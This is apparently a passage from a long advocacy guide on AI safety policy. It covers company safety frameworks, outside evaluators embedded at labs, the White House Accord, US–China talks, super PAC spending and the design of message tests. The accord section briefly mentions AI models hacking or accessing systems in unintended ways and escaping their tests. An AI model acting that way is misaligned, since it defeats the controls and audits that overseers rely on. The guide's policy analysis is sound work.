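An advocate can find out why an executive hesitates to support a testing rule by asking whether they would support it if their closest competitor had to pass the same test. If the executive says yes, more evidence of danger is unlikely to help, and the advocate should discuss how to bind the competitor to the rule. If the executive says no, they have some other objection. Perhaps they distrust the testers or doubt the danger.

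### Safety frameworks since Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework states which dangerous abilities a company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that they would set themselves.

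OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model. The update also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

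Anthropic had made a stronger promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped it in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is the position of A's persuaded chief executive, who tests alone only when she is far enough ahead. One can defend the change as honest, because a company that would have broken its promise under pressure has now said so in advance. But people wanted the promise because they expected competitive pressure. Anthropic could make the change without anyone's permission, whereas a legislature would have had to vote to repeal the test rule.

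Frameworks also leave each company to judge whether it has crossed its own thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger of AI automating the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read a later report by her colleagues as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders could debate this only because Anthropic had let METR see its data.

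### Whether the evaluators arrived

Anthropic had outside evaluators working inside the company by 15 October 2026. Six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI had announced agreements with four organisations by 16 November, and one of them, the non-profit lab Transluce, was due to start in early December.

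The terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and records; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
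| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same complaint about the other agreements and objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the evaluators' own announcements support much of the criticism.

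Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but thinks they don't fulfil Altman's September pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. To him, the work of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, looks like contract work because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. In its two assessments at OpenAI, by contrast, METR could set its own priorities within an agreed training run.

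Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This limit may matter more than it seems to, because staff are often the first to know that something has gone wrong, and the rule could delay the most useful findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the team can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Readers should therefore at least learn where the gaps are.

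METR's study of Anthropic's research shows how large such gaps can be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, replied that publishing the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He also said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), so it can't count as their first result.

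A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declined on 4 December to give the committee the full version. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. McCandlish's reason is good, but the redactions leave legislators relying on a report whose main evidence they can't see.

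Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Global Security Mag quotes him alongside others who praise the arrangement. A more basic difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they work for a public authority that can order it to change its conduct, while METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a release.

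The embedded evaluators are therefore a real voluntary commitment, and a fairly demanding one at Anthropic, but they are not the same as the test rule. Advocates can cite them in support of the rule, because a company that already lets outsiders examine unreleased models can hardly claim that independent testing is impossible.

### The charge of self-interest

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend rules, or the body that enforces them, to their own advantage. Critics suspect that AI companies call for safety rules to shut out smaller rivals. Critics also charge that talk of safety covers up financial trouble.

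In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that how fast Anthropic and OpenAI spend money may explain the call for a slowdown better than safety does. They also describe the companies' plans to coordinate as "cartelization" and would rather use existing laws. The financial explanation makes sense in the two-firm game. Each company spends heavily on its next model partly because the other does, so an agreement to slow down would let both save money.

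The evidence can support either reading. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, "given everything happening with safety". A company desperate for money would normally want to sell shares sooner, which counts against the charge. But a company with weak accounts might also welcome a respectable reason to keep its accounts private. METR's report is also ambiguous. It embarrassed Anthropic, but investors preparing for a share sale may have been pleased to read that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast.

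Opponents of a slowdown also have financial interests. Jensen Huang disagreed with Amodei's call, and his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers buy to race one another. Dismissing arguments because of a financial motive would rule out those on both sides.

A selfish motive doesn't make a rule bad. A company that makes seat belts may support them for profit, but the belts still save lives. Advocates can answer a charge of self-interest better by examining how a rule affects competition than by vouching for an executive's sincerity. Suppose testing a model costs $20 million. The test adds 0.2% to the cost for a company that spends $10 billion developing its model, but 20% for a challenger that has found a cheaper method and spends $100 million. Charging every developer the same fee would therefore protect the large company, whether or not its executives wanted that. To avoid this,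 the legislature could pay for the tests from public funds or charge each developer in proportion to its spending.

The choice of testers raises the same problem. A standards body set up by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could write tests that suit their own methods. The test rule has an independent body write the tests instead, and advocates should expect company lobbyists who support the rule in principle to ask for seats on it. The body will need some technical advice from the companies, because few others know how the newest models work. But it can take advice from developers, including small ones, without letting any of them vote on what counts as a pass.

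The charge of forming a cartel is strongest against a private agreement, in which companies that ought to compete decide together how fast to improve their products. A public rule avoids much of this danger, because legislators can debate it openly and courts can review it. An executive who wants protection from reckless rivals can get it from such a rule without meeting them.

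## One message before many public and private audiences

An advocate might tell a company's board that nearly every model will pass the test rule, and tell protesters that hardly any will. This works only until one group learns what the other was told, which could easily happen. Company employees go to protests, congressional staff read the trade press, and foreign governments study American speeches.

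A campaign that addresses legislators, agencies, companies, voters and foreign governments also depends on people it has never briefed. Supporters pass the argument on in their own words, so García Martínez tells advocates not to make arguments that others can't repeat. Opponents respond to whichever version is easiest to attack.

### Different reasons for the same rule

An advocate can safely give each audience a different reason for the test rule, as long as every description of the rule agrees.

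| Audience | A reason to lead with | A tempting promise |
|---|---|---|
| Defence committee | The rule would help keep attack tools from hostile states | "Models for the armed forces will be exempt" |
| Agency | Its staff would see test results that they now have to ask for | "Your staff will write the tests" |
| Company | Competitors would have to pass the same test | "Nearly every model will pass" |
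| Voters | Someone other than the seller would check the product | "Hardly any model will pass" |
| Chinese government | Both countries need models that obey their operators | "It will slow American companies down" |

All the reasons in the middle column can be true at once. A voter might become suspicious if she learned that companies like the rule because it binds their competitors, but nobody would have lied to her. The promises in the last column either contradict one another or change the rule.

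### When tailoring stops paying

Suppose that contradictory tailored messages win the support of 60% of each audience, but that support falls to 20% everywhere if someone exposes the contradiction. One common message wins 45%, whoever compares notes. If *p* is the probability of exposure, the average support from tailoring is

60(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 60 − 40*p*

This equals 45 when *p* is 0.375, so tailoring wins more support on average only if the chance of exposure is below 37.5%.

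The numbers are invented, so we should check how much the answer depends on them. The break-even probability of exposure is the advantage of tailoring over the common message, divided by the support that exposure would destroy.

| Assumption | Tailoring stops paying when exposure is more likely than |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 37.5% |
| The common message wins 50% | 25% |
| The common message wins only 35% | 62.5% |
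| Exposure leaves no support at all | 25% |
| Exposure leaves 40% support | 75% |

The number of audiences matters as much as any of these figures. Suppose each pair of audiences has a 10% chance of discovering a contradiction, independently of the other pairs. Two audiences make one pair, so the chance of exposure is 10%. Three audiences make three pairs, which raises the chance to 27%. With four audiences it is 47%, past the break-even point, and with five it is 65%. An advocate who judges each conversation separately and thinks each leak unlikely will badly underestimate the total risk.

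Average support isn't always the right goal. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get past a filibuster, so 41 senators can block one. If the figures applied to senators, a campaign using the common message could reliably block a bad bill but never pass a good one, while tailoring its message would give it at least a chance of passing one. A campaign that wants a new law is therefore more tempted to contradict itself than one defending an existing law.

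Advocates can avoid this problem by giving audiences different but compatible reasons. Suppose this approach wins 55%, slightly less than contradictory promises because nobody hears exactly what they would like, and loses nothing if audiences compare notes. It then does better than the common message in every case, and better than contradictory promises when the chance of exposure is above 12.5%. The calculation also leaves out the dishonesty of incompatible promises, which deceive people even if nobody finds out.

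### Agreeing without the same reasons

People can support the same measure while disagreeing about why it is needed, as the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence did. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement.

Vagueness about duties is riskier than vagueness about reasons. If a bill calls for "appropriate testing", a company can take this to mean its own tests while an advocate takes it to mean tests by an independent body. Both will support the bill, but one of them won't get the testing it expected. When an agreement brings together unlikely partners, advocates should check whether its wording is vague about reasons or about duties. Two agreements from autumn 2026 were vague about both, in different proportions.

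### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Trump had said the claim that AI would destroy the world was a hoax, while the heads of several of these companies had publicly warned of catastrophe.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

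1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
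4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

The signatories can accept all of this without agreeing about extinction. Trump could sign because the text presents the controls as a way to build trust and make the technology behave "as intended", which any manufacturer would want. An executive who fears losing control of AI could sign the same text, because a model that escapes its test is not behaving as intended. Mark Zuckerberg, who had been unenthusiastic about a slowdown, called the accord "a significant positive step".

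The duties are clearer than the reasons, but they leave much unspecified. The accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own examiner. A company must fix the problems it finds, but unlike the test rule, none of the four layers requires it to hold a model back until it has fixed them.

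*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and created no new regulatory requirements. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". An advocate can quote this to a senator as evidence that six companies are open to a law, while a lobbyist can stress the word "may" to argue that they haven't committed to supporting one.

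OpenAI later counted its outside assessments towards the accord. This could mean that the accord was working, or that the company had relabelled something Altman had already promised.

### A new name for AI

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, Business Standard reported. He dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake.

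Advocates use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than today's, but the White House's term, "Super Intelligence", also covers systems that companies already sell. An American official who hears that a group wants to "ban superintelligence" could now reasonably think it wants to ban chatbots. The official might also assume that an accord on "Super Intelligence" already deals with the danger the group is worried about.

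Campaigns that work in several countries can't solve this by adopting the American term, because British and Chinese officials still use the old one. They are safer describing what they mean ("AI that can outperform people at almost everything") and using the label afterwards, if at all.

### The US–China dialogue

In September, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced talks on the dangers and advantages of AI, but used different names for them. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". Both governments also promised a channel for communicating about incidents and another exchange in November, according to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

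Apart from the name, the commitments were nearly identical. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice, and did not confirm or deny Trump's claim that Xi liked the term (The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*). Each government could use its own term at home because the duty to talk didn't depend on the wording.

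The two leaders disagreed much more about the purpose of the talks. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to a country it was beating. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping the technology under human control.

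Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the dialogue more substance on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods doesn't oblige anyone to use them, although the plan sounds very close to the test rule. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that Bessent also didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet.

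The Shenzhen meeting also produced an understanding on military AI, which Bessent described in two ways in one interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by the technology, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

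The dialogue and the military understanding both count as public stances. In the dialogue, the governments used different words for the same modest duty, and little harm came of it. Advocates should worry more about the military understanding, where the governments appear to share the words but it is unclear how much those words require of them.

### How competing frames affect opinion

Audiences for AI policy usually hear several sides, while people in most framing experiments hear only one. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested what happens when frames compete, using a proposal to limit urban growth and an extremist group's request to hold a rally.

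The researchers first had people rate arguments to separate strong frames from weak ones. Preserving open space, for example, was a strong argument for limiting urban growth, and economic cost was a strong argument against it. They then randomly assigned adults and students to read one frame, several frames in different combinations, or none.

A strong frame changed opinions when people read it alone, but a weak frame did not, even when people read it twice. Reading two strong frames on opposite sides left people with opinions close to those of people who had read neither. When people read a strong frame and an opposing weak one, their opinions moved towards the strong frame's side, and the weak frame sometimes pushed them further in that direction.

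Chong and Druckman measured a frame's strength separately instead of inferring it from which side won, so their experiments avoid part of the circularity that Benford complained about. The experiments also suggest that an advocate whose warning fails to move an audience should try a different argument rather than repeat the warning.

However, the participants gave their opinions soon after reading, and they all paid attention to what the researchers gave them, whereas a legislator can ignore one side. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when time passes between competing messages, people tend to give most weight to the latest one. An advocate who briefs a committee in March may therefore lose to a lobbyist who visits the day before the vote.

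Nobody has rated the main arguments about AI in this way for legislators or company leaders, so the strength of the three most common counter-frames is a matter of judgement. It probably differs between audiences.

### Losing to China

Trump gave the clearest version of this counter-frame in September, when he said of those calling for restraint, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." He treats safety measures as benefiting a rival, so a Chinese endorsement makes a measure look worse. If an advocate tells Chinese officials that the test rule would slow American companies, Trump can cite that statement as evidence for his claim.

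Trump also put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". If he is right, a one-month delay for testing would be at most about a twelfth of the lead. This is only Trump's estimate, but a listener who uses his argument will find it hard to reject his number. The advocate can add that Trump's Treasury secretary wants to discuss pre-release testing with the Chinese.

### Harm to innovation

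Opponents of AI rules tend to make this argument in two forms, which need different answers. The first is that rules delay useful products. The test rule would do this, since a model that could help design a drug would arrive a month later. The advocate should admit the delay, point out that the rule covers only frontier developers, and explain why the danger justifies waiting a month.

The other objection is that a "patchwork" of state laws makes companies follow many sets of rules at once. Someone who objects to having many sets of rules could support a single national test. But that test would put the advocate in a difficult position with allies who want to keep their state laws. If the advocate tells industry that a federal test would replace those laws and tells state legislators that it wouldn't, both groups will discover the contradiction when they read the bill.

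### The hoax

People who call AI risk a hoax deny that the problem exists, so arguments about remedies don't answer them. As with the sceptics in Engagious' dial tests, a documented incident will probably persuade them more than another warning.

The hoax frame also fits awkwardly with the fear of losing to China. If "whoever wins AI wins", as Trump has said, AI must be extremely powerful. Someone can hold both positions by believing that AI will always obey its owners. The disagreement is then about whether AI will obey, and the test rule would have an independent body look for evidence on that question. An advocate can ask for the test without first winning the argument about a hoax.

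### The super PACs and their messages

In the November 2026 midterm elections, both sides of the regulation debate took their messages to voters through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The super PAC Leading the Future opposes strict AI regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. On its website, the group promises "a positive, forward-looking agenda for AI innovation" (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026), and it supports candidates who oppose a patchwork of state rules (Fox News, *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, 2026). Another group, Public First, wants more government oversight. Anthropic had provided half of the $80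 million that Public First's fundraising arm had raised by the time of the Scripps report.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light national rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
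| Best-known win | Defeat of Alex Bores in a New York primary | Election of Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws |
| Best-known loss | Darline Graham's Senate seat in South Carolina | The same New York primary |

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence about its message, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI. The primary of Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, was a better test. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, so money alone can't explain the result. But one primary isn't enough to show whose message was better.

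Both groups were most active before the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Graham, a Republican in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, was an exception. Leading the Future and a closely linked group spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her, depending on the report, but she lost.

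Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, describe winning candidates in Texas and Ohio who campaigned on unease about data centres. But the Democrats did well across the country and would probably have gained seats whatever anyone said about AI. Voters who resent a data centre because of their electricity bills also haven't necessarily endorsed tests for dangerous models.

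### When a message reached the wrong audience

The Bores race also shows that when spending meant to influence elections becomes known, it can provoke opposition from a donor's own staff. Brockman had already given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same again. After the group helped to defeat Bores, many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew the second donation, NDTV Profit reported.

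Some OpenAI employees evidently saw a conflict between Brockman's donations and what the company said about safety, even though the donations were personal and OpenAI could consistently favour a national rule while its president opposed state ones. The campaign lost $25 million because of the employees' view.

Leading the Future couldn't control what the candidates it supported said, either. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, but he supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and said that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids". His position is compatible with light national rules because "guardrails" can mean almost anything, so advocates should ask legislators who use the word which rules they mean.

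### Whether policymakers follow the public's language

By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll. Advocates might hope legislators will now start to talk about AI the way their voters do.

In *Framing Contestation and Public Influence on Policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff compared about five million Twitter messages about AI from the public with messages about AI from members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. He measured how much each group used economic, geopolitical and ethical frames, then used time-series models to test whether changes in the public's language came before changes in Congress's.

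The public led Congress in paying attention to AI, but only when the public discussed AI's economic side. Public discussion of ethics did not lead members of Congress to talk more about ethics.

The results are consistent with influence but don't prove it, since a news story could reach Twitter first and Congress a few weeks later. Twitter users also differ from voters in general, and the study period ended before ChatGPT made AI a common subject of conversation. Schiff did not study talk of extinction as a separate frame. Still, the study gives advocates reason to doubt that public alarm will reach Congress unchanged, because legislators may notice that voters are worried about AI and respond by talking about jobs.

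This differs from the email experiment he ran with Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, in which state legislators paid as much attention to ethical messages as to economic ones. Both findings can be right. An email brings a request to a particular office, whereas a legislator has to notice a change in public conversation and then decide to join in. A direct briefing may therefore be a better way to raise an ethical argument than a social media campaign.

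### The risk that one party owns the issue

Political scientists say a party "owns" an issue when voters trust it more than its rivals to handle that issue. Ownership can help an advocate because the party has a reason to keep the subject in the news. But it can also make the other party's members treat support for the advocate's cause as disloyalty.

The midterms moved AI some way in this direction. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, said the new Democratic majority must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Ed Markey said technology executives would get so many subpoenas that they would need to plant forests to supply the paper. A Republican who supports the test rule would find it difficult to repeat either line, and so would the companies whose cooperation the rule depends on.

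The parties may not have settled into opposite camps. The conservatives in Engagious' dial tests supported specific safety measures, and Donalds sided with state regulation after winning as a Republican. Public First also backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. HR NEWS noted that polls before the election showed voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their vote, although the exit poll suggests this may have changed.

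Elections can polarise an issue even if nobody changes their mind. Several Republicans Public First supported lost, while it did better with Democrats, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. If Republicans who favour regulation lose their seats in a Democratic wave, the remaining Republicans will be more sceptical of it on average. Advocates then have fewer people who can introduce them to the rest of the party.

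This matters more because neither party can pass a law alone. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". He has an interest in discouraging his opponents, but he is right about the usual procedure, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Attacks on AI billionaires may have helped Democrats win seats, but an advocate who relies on those attacks to argue for the test rule will struggle to win Republican votes. Trump would be even harder to persuade, because he has just signed an accord with several of those billionaires.

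## Testing a message and judging whether it was adopted

An advocate choosing between a message that rallies Democrats and one that Republicans can repeat needs to know how each affects listeners. A well-designed test with enough participants can measure this. When a single governor makes the decision, the advocate has to infer a message's effect from the record instead.

### Designing the test

Suppose an advocate wants to know whether legislators are more likely to sign a statement backing the test rule after hearing about attacks on hospitals or after hearing about extinction. A sound test has five parts:

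1. Choose the outcome before collecting any data, and write it down. A signature is better than a rating of the message, because signing has a cost. An advocate who measures 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless message has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level.
2. Assign the messages at random. An advocate who chooses who hears what will tend to save the frightening version for people who seem ready for it.
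3. Include a control group, which hears something neutral of the same length, and groups that also hear an opposing message, since a lobbyist will supply one in real life.
4. Measure again some weeks later, because an effect that fades in a fortnight is no use if the vote is in the spring.
5. Test on the audience that matters. What moves an online survey panel may not move a committee.

### What weaker designs measure

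In a pilot study, Noah Wilson, who works in AI safety outreach, randomly gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts, then asked how it had changed their views. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

Respondents had to estimate their own change in concern right after reading a text with an obvious purpose. Some will give the answer they think the researcher wants, and 20 of the 100 were Wilson's friends and relatives. He had no control group, so nobody knows how many would have reported more concern after reading an unrelated text.

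Wilson could at least compare the four texts with one another. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). He also cites a "moderate" effect size, a Cohen's f of 0.228, as evidence that reading shifts opinion. But in this analysis, f measures how much the average scores for the four texts differ. If all four had raised concern by the same amount, however large, f would have been zero.

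In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people for their views before and after the event instead of asking how their views had changed. Both times, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The event, at Harvard on 11 March 2026, was about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in.

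The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. But people chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median could jump 20 points when the person in the middle moved up one range. The mean rose only 6 points, and 61% of the 89 people who completed both surveys did not change their answer.

Of the 35 attendees whose answers changed, 29 went up and six went down, which is very unlikely to be chance. The arguments may have moved them, or they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison. Those who answered were also far from typical. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares acknowledge all these problems.

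They also found that newcomers' estimates moved most. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did, and two of the experts lowered theirs. Ten experts are too few to establish anything, but an advocate shouldn't assume that a talk that persuades the public will persuade a committee's technical staff.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, a survey by the research group AI Impacts, did include counterarguments and a control. In 2024, the group asked roughly 570 Americans, in four rounds, how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each person then read one argument and answered again. In the first round, counterarguments appeared below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. In the main round, which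 had 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. The average rise was about 1.3 points. As in the Engagious tests, this compares separate rounds, so something other than the counterarguments may have contributed to the difference.

The control text argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music. It ranked ninth of the 11 texts at raising estimates, but third when people rated how compelling the texts were. This casts some doubt on any study that ranks messages by how compelling people find them, including the survey that ranked messages about jobs and children above those about extinction.

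The answer format also affected people's estimates. They changed their estimates much more often with a slider than with buttons, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Their initial estimates were lower with buttons, perhaps because a button for "less than 1%" made a low answer seem acceptable. The argument from expert opinion did worst, probably because, as one reader noticed, it put the experts' estimate at around 5% and many participants had started higher.

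Two smaller randomised experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, tested ways to build support for international cooperation on AI. One asked participants whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligence, and kept asking until most concluded that they would trust nobody. The other had its participants imagine being president and deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation.

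The exercises may still have been useful. With two groups of about 20, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is far larger than most messages produce. Attitudes also had little room to rise, since agreement that no single country should control superintelligence averaged above 6 on a seven-point scale. One commenter suspected that people would say the same about a single country controlling anything.

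In the imaginary crisis, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals ordered the strike, although the two groups' attitudes to cooperation were statistically indistinguishable. An advocate who had measured only attitudes would have missed this disagreement.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose an advocate wants to find out whether a new message can raise sign-ups from 33% to 48%, roughly the rates that ControlAI's campaign reported in 2025 and 2026. The number of people needed for each message is approximately

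*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.33, *p*₂ is 0.48 and *p̄* is their average, 0.405. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The top of the fraction comes to about 3.75 and the bottom to 0.0225, so the advocate needs about 167 people per message, or 334 in all.

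The number grows quickly as the effect shrinks:

| Rise from 33% | People needed per message |
|---|---|
| 23 points | About 72 |
| 15 points | 167 |
| 10 points | About 370 |
| 5 points | About 1,440 |

Splitting ControlAI's 140 introductory briefings into two groups of 70 would have been enough to detect a rise of about 23 points. If the new message really added 15 points, a test of that size would miss the improvement 56% of the time. When the test did detect the improvement, it would exaggerate it, because only a gap of about 16 points or more would count as statistically significant.

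These figures hold only if everyone stays in the study. If one person in five can't be reached for the later measurement, the advocate has to start with about 209 people per message.

### Testing on a legislature

By February 2026, García Martínez had briefed 126 parliamentarians in about 18 months. At that rate, briefing 334 would take about four years, during which AI, the government and the list of existing signatories would all change. The US Senate is too small for the test, which could not detect a rise of less than about 28 points even if all 100 senators took part.

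Legislators also talk to each other, and Zelizer found that briefing one affected an officemate. If officemates hear different messages, each group is therefore exposed to some of the other group's message. The advocate can avoid this by giving everyone in an office the same message, but officemates tend to think alike, so two of them provide less information than two legislators from different offices. If each office has *m* legislators and the correlation between their responses is *ρ*, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With pairs of officemates and a correlation of 0.3, the advocate needs about 217 people per message instead of 167.

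State legislatures allow larger samples. Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 offices, about 1,200 per message, but could measure only clicks and attendance. Zelizer had far fewer legislators, but he briefed each one on only some of the bills in his study, so he could compare how the same person treated bills with and without a briefing. An advocate with a single bill can't make that comparison. Testing the wording on local councillors or legislative staff first would be a reasonable compromise, if the advocate treats the result as a hint.

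### Tracing a single case

Case tracing means reconstructing how one decision came about. The advocate lists the rival explanations, works out what evidence the record would contain if each were true, and then looks for it. Drafts, amendments, votes and letters are the best evidence, much stronger than a victory speech, because people produced them before they knew the outcome.

Case tracing is most useful when one thing changes and another doesn't, for example when a bill keeps its name but loses one of the duties it would have imposed. It can't produce an effect size, and it can lead to the error Benford criticized, starting from a success and crediting the frame for it. Comparing a success with an earlier failure makes that error easier to avoid.

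### California's two bills

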